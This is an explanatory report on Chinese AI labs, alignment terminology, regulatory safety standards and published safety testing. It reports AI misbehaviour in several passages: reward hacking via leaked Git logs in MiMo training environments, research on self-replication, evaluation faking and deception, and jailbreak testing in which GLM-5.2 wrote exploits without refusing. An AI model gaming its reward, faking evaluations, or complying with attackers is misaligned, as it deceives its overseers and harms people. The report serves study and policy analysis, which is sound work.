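In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 11 points higher than V3.2, mostly because of higher accuracy. The July update to V4-Flash instead lowered the hallucination rate by 12 points while accuracy stayed at 37%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) considered consistent with the model's unchanged size. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but it is a poor way to add facts.

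Kimi models improved first by declining to answer more often and then by answering more questions correctly. The hallucination rate fell from about 65% for K2.5 to 39% for K2.6. Kimi K3 then raised accuracy from 33% to 46%, but its hallucination rate rose to 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't answer correctly, and K3 had fewer of those questions. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28%. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, and larger models generally hold more facts.

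Whether K3 is more reliable than GLM-5.2 depends on the penalty for wrong answers. K3 leads by 14 points when a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a correct one adds. If a wrong answer subtracted three times as much, which might suit medicine, the lead would shrink to about one point, and V4-Flash would be far behind both.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by two Claude models with 48 and 46. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash a score of −5. This is probably a real improvement on V4-Flash's −16, although the two scores come from different versions of the test. V4.1-Flash is also nearly twice as large, so some of the gain may come from additional knowledge.

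A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. In June, MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the developers of MiniCPM-V, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. A model that small can't know much about law or medicine, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to. Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, as the AI researcher Raschka explains. Laboratories competing for a place on the index therefore have some reason to teach models to abstain, but more reason to add knowledge.

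## How Chinese developers discuss alignment

In public, people who use Chinese open-weight models mostly discuss practical problems, such as how to fine-tune a model or fit it into memory, and seldom ask about refusals or safety training. Visitors to a 2026 conference in Shanghai heard that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as obeying government rules. But Chinese universities and research institutes are publishing more papers on deception by AI systems and on loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct a system.

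### A question about Qwen-14B-Chat

On the Hugging Face page for Qwen-14B-Chat, one of Alibaba's early open chat models, the user puffy310 asked about the company's alignment data. Puffy310 called the model's alignment "incredible" and thought the open-source community could benefit from the discussion. The Qwen team pointed to its technical report, said it could not disclose more, and closed the thread.

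Another team could rebuild much of the PPO training from the report, but not the preferences, because Alibaba did not publish the annotators' judgements.

It is also unclear whether puffy310 used "alignment" to mean that the model followed instructions well, wrote pleasantly or refused the right requests, and the Qwen team did not ask. This is a single short exchange, but it is consistent with Chinese laboratories' usual practice of publishing the algorithm without the preference data.

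### What users ask about

Liu and colleagues labelled by hand the topics of their 662 Hugging Face threads about 38 popular models, 12 of which are Chinese or based on a Chinese model. The people posting could be anywhere in the world, so the counts describe users of open models in general better than they describe Chinese developers.

| Topic | Threads |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the output, including some hallucinations | 53 |
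| Fine-tuning | 49 |
| GPU and memory use | 27 |
| Hardware requirements | 18 |
| Reproducing published scores | 7 |
| Training data | 7 |
| Leaderboard scores | 5 |
| Training settings | 4 |
| Content moderation | 2 |
| Bias and fairness | 2 |

A thread can appear in more than one row. The complaints about moderation were mainly that a model blocked mildly sensitive requests.

Two threads out of 662 probably understates how much people care about refusals, because Liu and colleagues excluded models whose pages consisted mostly of political or non-technical debate. Their example is R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions that Chinese models avoid. The debate on its page was probably about refusals.

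In about a fifth of the fine-tuning threads, users wanted help with the process itself. One user planned to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Korean data and asked whether to start from the pretrained model or the chat version. The choice affects how much of Meta's alignment training the Korean model will keep, but the user asked only because the chat version did not support Korean. Developers may often make decisions that affect safety training without thinking of them as safety decisions.

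In-person conversations seem more open than the Qwen thread. *Whale Brothers*, an essay on Chinese developer communities, describes how Florian Brand, a doctoral researcher in Germany, toured more than a dozen Chinese AI laboratories. He found the researchers humble, full of admiration for rival laboratories, and willing to talk about unfinished work. The essay also quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of ModelBest, who said that open source had become "politically correct" among Chinese programmers. Laboratories are at their most welcoming during an organised tour, but the visits still suggest that staff share things in conversation that a company would not post under its own name.

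### "Duiqi": following instructions

The Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), which means lining things up. Like the English word, it often refers to making models follow instructions rather than to safety. Foreign readers who associate "alignment" with AI safety can therefore mistake an announcement about clearer answers for one about safety training.

Safety researchers in China also seem to put a lot of weight on obedience. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* recounts the American podcaster Nathan Labenz's two weeks in the country in July 2026. Anthropic has written a "constitution" describing the character and values it wants Claude to have, and Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was attempting something similar based on Confucian thought, but nobody was. One professor explained that their generation probably knew less about traditional philosophy than any other in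 Chinese history, since they were all engineers.

Labenz concluded that Chinese safety researchers firmly preferred clear rules and reliable compliance to giving a model its own character. If so, the two meanings of *duiqi* are closer in China than they may seem, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also easier to control. But following instructions is only safe if the person giving them has good intentions. Labenz's account is based on conversations with people he does not name, and Anthropic sponsored the episode.

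Many laboratory leaders also have a fairly practical idea of what they are building. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) similarly had the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond it. These companies do discuss self-improving AI, though. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

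### "Anquan": safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so ChinAI translates the title of a Chinese government-linked study as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". According to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in Chinese discussions of AI the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to AI systems escaping control.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) discusses one example, an essay on AI *anquan* that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. His proposed remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of data and online information. English readers who saw only "AI safety" in a translated headline would expect a very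 different essay.

*Anquan* can mean more than censorship. In July 2026 Xi Jinping ended a speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai by calling for better measures against "loss of control". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, agrees with the China scholar Matt Sheehan that "control" here covers more than an AI system going rogue, but thinks Xi certainly wants to avoid such disasters too. Labenz similarly called the cynical reading, that Xi meant the Party's control of society, incomplete rather than wrong.

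In the same speech, Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that the phrase goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some observers also read too much into this line, taking it as a full endorsement of open-weight releases.

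A third case came in November, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned about *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). jacquesthibs translates this as "intelligence explosion", the usual English term for AI rapidly improving itself, but notes that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The exact translation is less important because the article also warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

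### A DeepSeek engineer's essay

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a widely read essay on WeChat on 13 September 2026, soon after the company released V4.1-Flash. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run quickly on a chip. He expected that within six months to a year AI would write them as well as he could, but he felt he had to keep going because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped.

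*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the essay. Liu most feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves. He wanted the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everyone, and said this was why he stayed at DeepSeek. He especially distrusted Anthropic, and wrote that its control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

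Comments were overwhelmingly supportive, both under the essay and on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social network Xiaohongshu. Some commenters dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about AI risk as alarmist. The news outlets Huxiu, 36Kr and state-owned Yicai also covered the essay sympathetically.

Liu sees releasing the weights as protection against concentrated power, which is a safety argument in one sense, but it has no bearing on what a model should refuse or how to train it. The essay is also weak evidence of what most laboratory staff believe, because people who disagreed had little reason to join a sympathetic comment thread. Censorship may hide other opinions too. Liu cut short a passage about communism, remarking that it might not get past the censors if he went on.

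### Safety as a compliance duty

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to laboratory leaders and others around the July conference. He concluded that laboratories generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. They pay fairly little attention to people using AI to make weapons, and loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

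Lee suggests that developers find it harder to prioritize a catastrophe that might happen years later because a chatbot that gives a politically sensitive answer can get them into trouble now, and this may threaten their company's future business.

Several people told Graylin that American chip controls made the problem worse, because labs short of computing power were more likely to test less thoroughly. This argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that want more chips. A shortage of computing power would not fully explain why so few people work on safety.

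In November 2026, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimated that each of the main Chinese AI companies had only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. This figure is rough, but it is the best available. CMLKevin and Sun run a large Chinese AI safety community, and laboratory employees often take its courses. Employees told them that project leads wanted senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies considered delays too costly.

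Their main concern is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. Xiaomi published the training environments for its MiMo v2.6 model, and according to CMLKevin and Sun, two-thirds of them leaked information through Git logs, the records of past changes to the code. A model asked to fix a program could find the answer in the log, pass the automatic test and get the full reward. Training would then teach it to cheat, and CMLKevin and Sun worry that this could lead to other dangerous behaviour. They propose to send their own staff into laboratories to find such faults and are seeking donations and investment, so they have an interest in showing that the companies need help.

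This evidence is anecdotal, though the accounts agree with one another. Graylin does not name the people he talked to or say how many laboratories they represented, and CMLKevin and Sun do not explain how they reached their estimate.

Some Chinese companies do more about safety than the rules require, or at least pay attention to it. By Cognitive Revolution's count, five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. One large technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents and a new safety department at ByteDance. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

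### Research on deception and loss of control

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, also counts Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers the field's early growth, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 edition.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
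| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15, on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The number of papers has grown almost fourfold in about two years. The later figures are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet, and they depend on which papers Concordia AI considers relevant. Labenz guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred such papers a month. If so, China's output could be about the same or several times smaller.

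Several of the Chinese papers address problems largely unrelated to content rules. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) studies models that copy themselves. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examines whether models behave differently during safety tests, and *DeceptionBench* (2025) tests for deception in realistic situations. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) looks for a gap between a model's obedient answers and what it represents internally. Cognitive Revolution matches most of these with similar Western work.

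Chinese researchers openly acknowledge American and British influence. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua University, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. In their slides, they credited earlier work by American and British groups, including METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Labenz found no coverage of the launch in English. But a professor who had published extensively on AI safety told him that colleagues did not exchange estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did.

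The two accounts of Chinese AI safety can both be right because they largely describe different people. Of the 28 key groups, 20 are at universities. Independent researchers have few full-time jobs and "basically no money", according to Nick Corvino, quoted by EconoTimes. The main link between research and large-scale model building is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the InternLM models and co-authored about a tenth of the papers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. At WAIC, he described testing a model's abilities, safety and tool use together throughout its development. Triolo took this to mean that the laboratory was treating safety as an engineering problem as well as a compliance matter.

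Researchers who publish on loss of control do not necessarily have much influence over policy. Lee thinks they have far less authority than the ministries in charge of security and industry. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near future.

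## Government rules that set what models are aligned to

Chinese rules for public chatbots are detailed enough for developers to train on. A developer has to test its model for 31 kinds of risky content. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it is meant to refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it is meant to answer. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, not to weights posted for download. But the tests measure the model's output before any filter, so much of the required behaviour ends up in the weights.

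### From a regulation to a training example

Seven Chinese central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures are binding and took effect on 15 August 2023. They require chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Providers must also try to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and optimise the model.

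Some articles of the Measures deal directly with alignment training. A company that uses human annotators must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. If a company finds that its chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the problem to the authorities. But the Measures contain no tests or pass marks, so a developer could not tell from them how well a model had to behave.

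In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, which specifies 31 risks, question banks and pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then turned these requirements into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. It kept the same risks, question banks and pass marks, and took effect on 1 November 2025.

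| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, occupation, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
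| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Suppose a developer is working on occupation-based discrimination. Following the standard, it might proceed like this:

1. It writes at least 50 questions that could draw out such content, for example a request for a speech on why cleaners deserve no respect.
2. Annotators label the model's answers under written rules or write better ones, and a different person reviews every item.
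3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the approved answers.
4. It tests the model again, and repeats the tests after important updates.

The standard mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves the choice of algorithm to the developer. The government influences which answers count as better. A laboratory could, for example, use DPO and mark a respectful answer as preferred to an insulting one.

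Some laboratories had organised this kind of work before TC260-003 came out. In early 2024, Yu noted in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that DeepSeek had a twenty-person group writing test cases for its safety categories. The group varied the wording to make the model harder for users to trick.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, 01.AI and ModelBest helped draft the national standard, along with Fudan, Peking and Tsinghua universities. Competing companies therefore had a say in the tests that all of them now face, which probably helped keep the pass marks achievable.

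The official categories may also spread through open datasets. The national-security and public-order harms in Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF resemble items in the first group of the standard, but this doesn't prove the university took them from the rules.

### The pass marks and what they miss

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
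| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

For the content test, people check one sample of answers, and software checks another using keyword lists or classifiers. The developer must also check its training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must then be clean, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software.

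A model that refused every question would do well on the first two tests, because its responses would contain almost no risky content and it would refuse every question it should. It would fail the third, which allows at most 15 wrongful refusals out of 300 questions.

The third test also affects how a model talks about politics, because the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore has to train the model to give answers that pass the content test, and can't just train it to refuse every question that mentions the government. This takes more training data and puts more of the official position into the model.

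A model can give risky answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse can also pass by chance, with a probability of about 10% on a random sample of 300. The developer writes its own questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model. It does not require the developer to keep training questions separate from test questions, so a good score may partly reflect training on the test questions. Monthly updates to the banks should reduce this problem.

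The rules require surprisingly little testing for dangerous knowledge. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas from household cleaners would probably count as endangering health, a category that requires only 20 test questions for everything from poisons to bad diets. The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only the first two groups of risks, so it might contain no such request. A laboratory could therefore pass all three tests with a model that handles political topics carefully but explains how to make toxic gas.

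TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophic risks, and recommends that regulators require tests for those too.

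### An assistant goes through filing

Suppose a small company wants to offer the Chinese public a household-advice chatbot built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The process, as TC260-003 and the Measures set it out, would go roughly as follows:

1. The company decides whether it has to file. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a vague phrase that could easily include a general chatbot.
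2. It checks that Alibaba has filed the Qwen model. TC260-003 requires anyone building on another company's base model to use a filed one.
3. It checks its own fine-tuning data, builds the question banks and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and runs the tests. It may do this itself or hire an outside assessor.
4. It writes a report that marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. It can use a different safety measure from the one in the document if it proves that the measure works as well.
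5. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative, its head of safety assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance sign the report.
6. It submits the report to the authorities. Once the service is live, the app has to show the model's name and filing number, according to China Policy.
7. Its staff monitor the chatbot's answers and retrain the model when they find illegal content.

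The report can conclude that the company only partly meets the requirements, as long as it explains the failures and includes a plan to fix them. TC260-003 does not specify whether the CAC would then reject the filing.

The rule about filed base models makes the large laboratories' alignment training more influential. A company that chooses Qwen starts with a model that Alibaba has already trained for the same tests, so it has less work than it would with an unfiled foreign model. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, though the Measures still require companies to use base models from lawful sources.

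Filing has become routine. Yu reported that the CAC had approved about 40 models and applications by early 2024. By China Policy's count, companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, and registered another 435 applications.

### Public services and downloadable weights

The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. On a plain reading, a lab that only posts weights on Hugging Face does not have to file. A company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China must file if the service can influence public opinion. Offering the model through an API also counts as providing a service.

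The exemption probably matters less to the biggest laboratories than it seems to, because they also run public chatbots in China, and training a second version without the required behaviour would cost extra. Developers also have a reason to change the weights themselves. The tests measure what the model generates before any further processing, so a company can't meet the 90% pass mark just by adding a filter.

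| Control | Where it works | Does it come with the download? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing banned material from training data | Weights | Yes |
| Safety fine-tuning and trained refusals | Weights | Yes |
| Retraining after illegal output | Weights | Only in later versions |
| Keyword and classifier checks on users' questions | Service | No |
| Suspending users who keep entering banned content | Service | No |
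| Staff who monitor answers | Service | No |
| Keyword checks on a phone or other device | Device software | No |

The 2025 standard added the last row. A company that puts a model on its customers' phones must include a safety module that reviews answers, keeps logs and downloads new keyword lists when the phone is online.

Yu tried to separate the two kinds of control by asking the same political questions on Hugging Face and on Chinese platforms. Qwen's answer on Hugging Face defended people's right to mock national leaders, while its answer on ModelScope was that this depended on the political system. Baichuan's answers also sometimes differed between platforms, but DeepSeek's followed the government's line on both. This suggests that DeepSeek had trained more of the required behaviour into its weights. But the test was small, and Qwen and Baichuan sometimes gave contradictory answers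 on the same platform, so some of the differences may have been due to chance.

The CAC's recurring "clear and bright" campaigns, which started as clean-ups of online content, now extend to the open-source communities where developers share models. China Policy writes that the authorities can penalise hosts that fail to verify users' identities or to promptly remove problematic datasets and models. A laboratory that posts weights on a Chinese site may therefore face some pressure even if it has no duty to file.

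### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The broader AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers some dangers that the chatbot tests leave out. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The non-binding framework matches nearly 30 risks with technical countermeasures.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One risk is that a flaw in a base model passes to the models that other developers fine-tune from it, by the same route as alignment training. The other is that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The only proposed remedy is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

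The framework is more specific about loss of control. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations and keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. The last measure seems the most useful for open-weight models because it affects every copy, including those on other people's computers, which the developer cannot switch off.

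China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new goal of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, because they expect control of political content to remain the government's priority and think the government still gives more weight to development than to risk.

Non-binding advice can become a standard quickly in China. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The grades would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

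TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. The new version adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority", so the concern about self-improvement has not led TC260 to recommend slowing down.

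| Document | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Binding regulation |
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | Technical document that companies use for filing |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Recommended national standard |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | October 2025 | Binding law, with new language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2025 and September 2026 | Guidance |

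The national standard has more influence than its "recommended" status suggests, because its stated purpose is to support filing and testing. A company that ignored it would need another way to show that its chatbot met the binding Measures. However, the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast.

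### The 2026 debate over open weights

None of these documents requires a model to pass a test before a laboratory publishes its weights. By summer 2026 some analysts expected this to change. Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who thought China might decide that open models were too dangerous to release once they approached the hacking and biological abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

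Xi Jinping supported both sides in his Shanghai speech on 17 July, following his call for open source with one to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster connects this pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that development and security depend on each other. The Interim Measures similarly commit to giving development and security equal emphasis. Two months after the speech, TC260 used Xi's words on risk and security almost unchanged as a guiding principle of Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

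Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see an emerging compromise in which the rules for releasing a model would depend on how sensitive it is. They cite a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a discussion organised by China's highest court. Under it, developers would only have to file basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed.

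Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may release openly. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. The list would come closer to testing the safety of the weights themselves than anything in the current rules, but it would be hard to apply, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding flaws in it.

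There are also arguments against new limits. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that could threaten China. The lack of computing power offers limited protection, however, because other developers can distil or compress a large model into a smaller one. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argues that the government should not simply apply the rules for closed models to open ones, but should divide responsibility among developers, platforms and users according to risk. Alibaba would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument has some force, because a laboratory can't monitor what strangers do with its weights.

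The evidence for a tiered system comes mostly from legal scholars and a commentary account run by state television. The ministry's meetings with companies are stronger evidence, but Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the idea has not reached legislation.

Webster's view that the government has not yet chosen fits this evidence better. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to lead to a crackdown.

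### The October export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The proposed bans cover core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data, and for agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

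The draft would also cover companies that deploy models abroad that contain restricted technology, but not those that let foreign customers use a model through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which Brand and Lambert describe as automatic approval.

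The draft looks a little like Chen's proposal, although its purpose is to control exports:

| Level of control | Chen's proposal | October draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightest | Filing for basic open-source technology | Exemption for technology that is already public |
| Middle | Security assessment and export controls for frontier technology | Licences for restricted technology, with a simpler process for open source |
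| Strictest | Little or no open release of technology central to national security | Ban on exporting technology tied to sensitive national data, defence or core government work |

The strictest level depends on a model's training data and users, not on whether it could help someone build a weapon. Huang's proposed list would target dangerous abilities directly.

How much the open-source exemption protects developers will depend on how officials handle new models. A model is not public until its developer releases it, so the first upload to a foreign site could require a licence if the model contains listed technology. Automatic approval would make the licence a formality, but it would give the ministry a procedure it could later tighten without a new law.

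The ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Part of it already affects companies, which have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). Open releases have continued, and Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face about three weeks after the draft appeared.

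## Safety tests and release policies at Chinese laboratories

Safety testing has spread among Chinese laboratories much more slowly than training methods. By September 2026, nine of China's leading developers had published safety results for fewer than one in 25 of their models. Independent testers have found that these models refuse many openly harmful requests but do much worse when an attacker persists or when they run without external filters. In December DeepSeek announced that its most capable models would have to pass extra checks before it released their weights.

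### How often companies publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 3.6% of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the totals, citing Reuters.

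| Finding | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available by launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 presumably had some disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

SemiAnalysis could count only public results, and companies may also test privately. Some do, because China's filing system requires it, though the required tests barely cover dangerous knowledge. SemiAnalysis also counted a minor variant the same as a flagship model. Cognitive Revolution counted companies instead and found that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. A company can qualify by testing a single model, which helps explain the difference between the two findings.

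For open-weight models, the nine results available by launch may matter most, because the other 22 came too late to stop a bad release. A company that finds a serious problem in a hosted model can change or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that others have already copied.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures don't show how far those companies are behind American ones. American companies publish more about their safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

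### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek has published unusually direct evidence of how much a filter can change how safe a model appears. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the controls around the company's R1 service. Software checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords and sends any conversation that contains one to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions for judging whether it is safe. DeepSeek can then block the answer.

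The filter is not part of R1. It consists of a keyword list, instructions for V3 and the server software that connects them, while the R1 download contains the model's parameters and the files needed to run them. DeepSeek advised developers to add similar controls and could publish its own, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

DeepSeek measured the difference on HarmBench, an American collection of harmful requests. The scores are the percentage of responses that were safe.

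| Model | With the filter | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| R1, final answer only | 96.3 | 58.0 |
| R1, reasoning and answer | 89.3 | 35.0 |

Without the filter, nearly two-thirds of R1's full responses, which include its reasoning, were unsafe. The safety score rises to 58% when the test ignores the reasoning, so some of the harmful material appeared only there. But anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning too.

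R1's average over six public safety tests looks much better. It scored 95.0% with the filter, slightly above the 94.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 85.9% without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench. The 95.0% measures the safety of DeepSeek's hosted service, so it would have misled a company that planned to download R1.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in summer 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of a US model from six months earlier. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to attacks on agents.

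| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 openly harmful requests, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both times |
| Writing exploits | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked questions from a private collection | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than US models |
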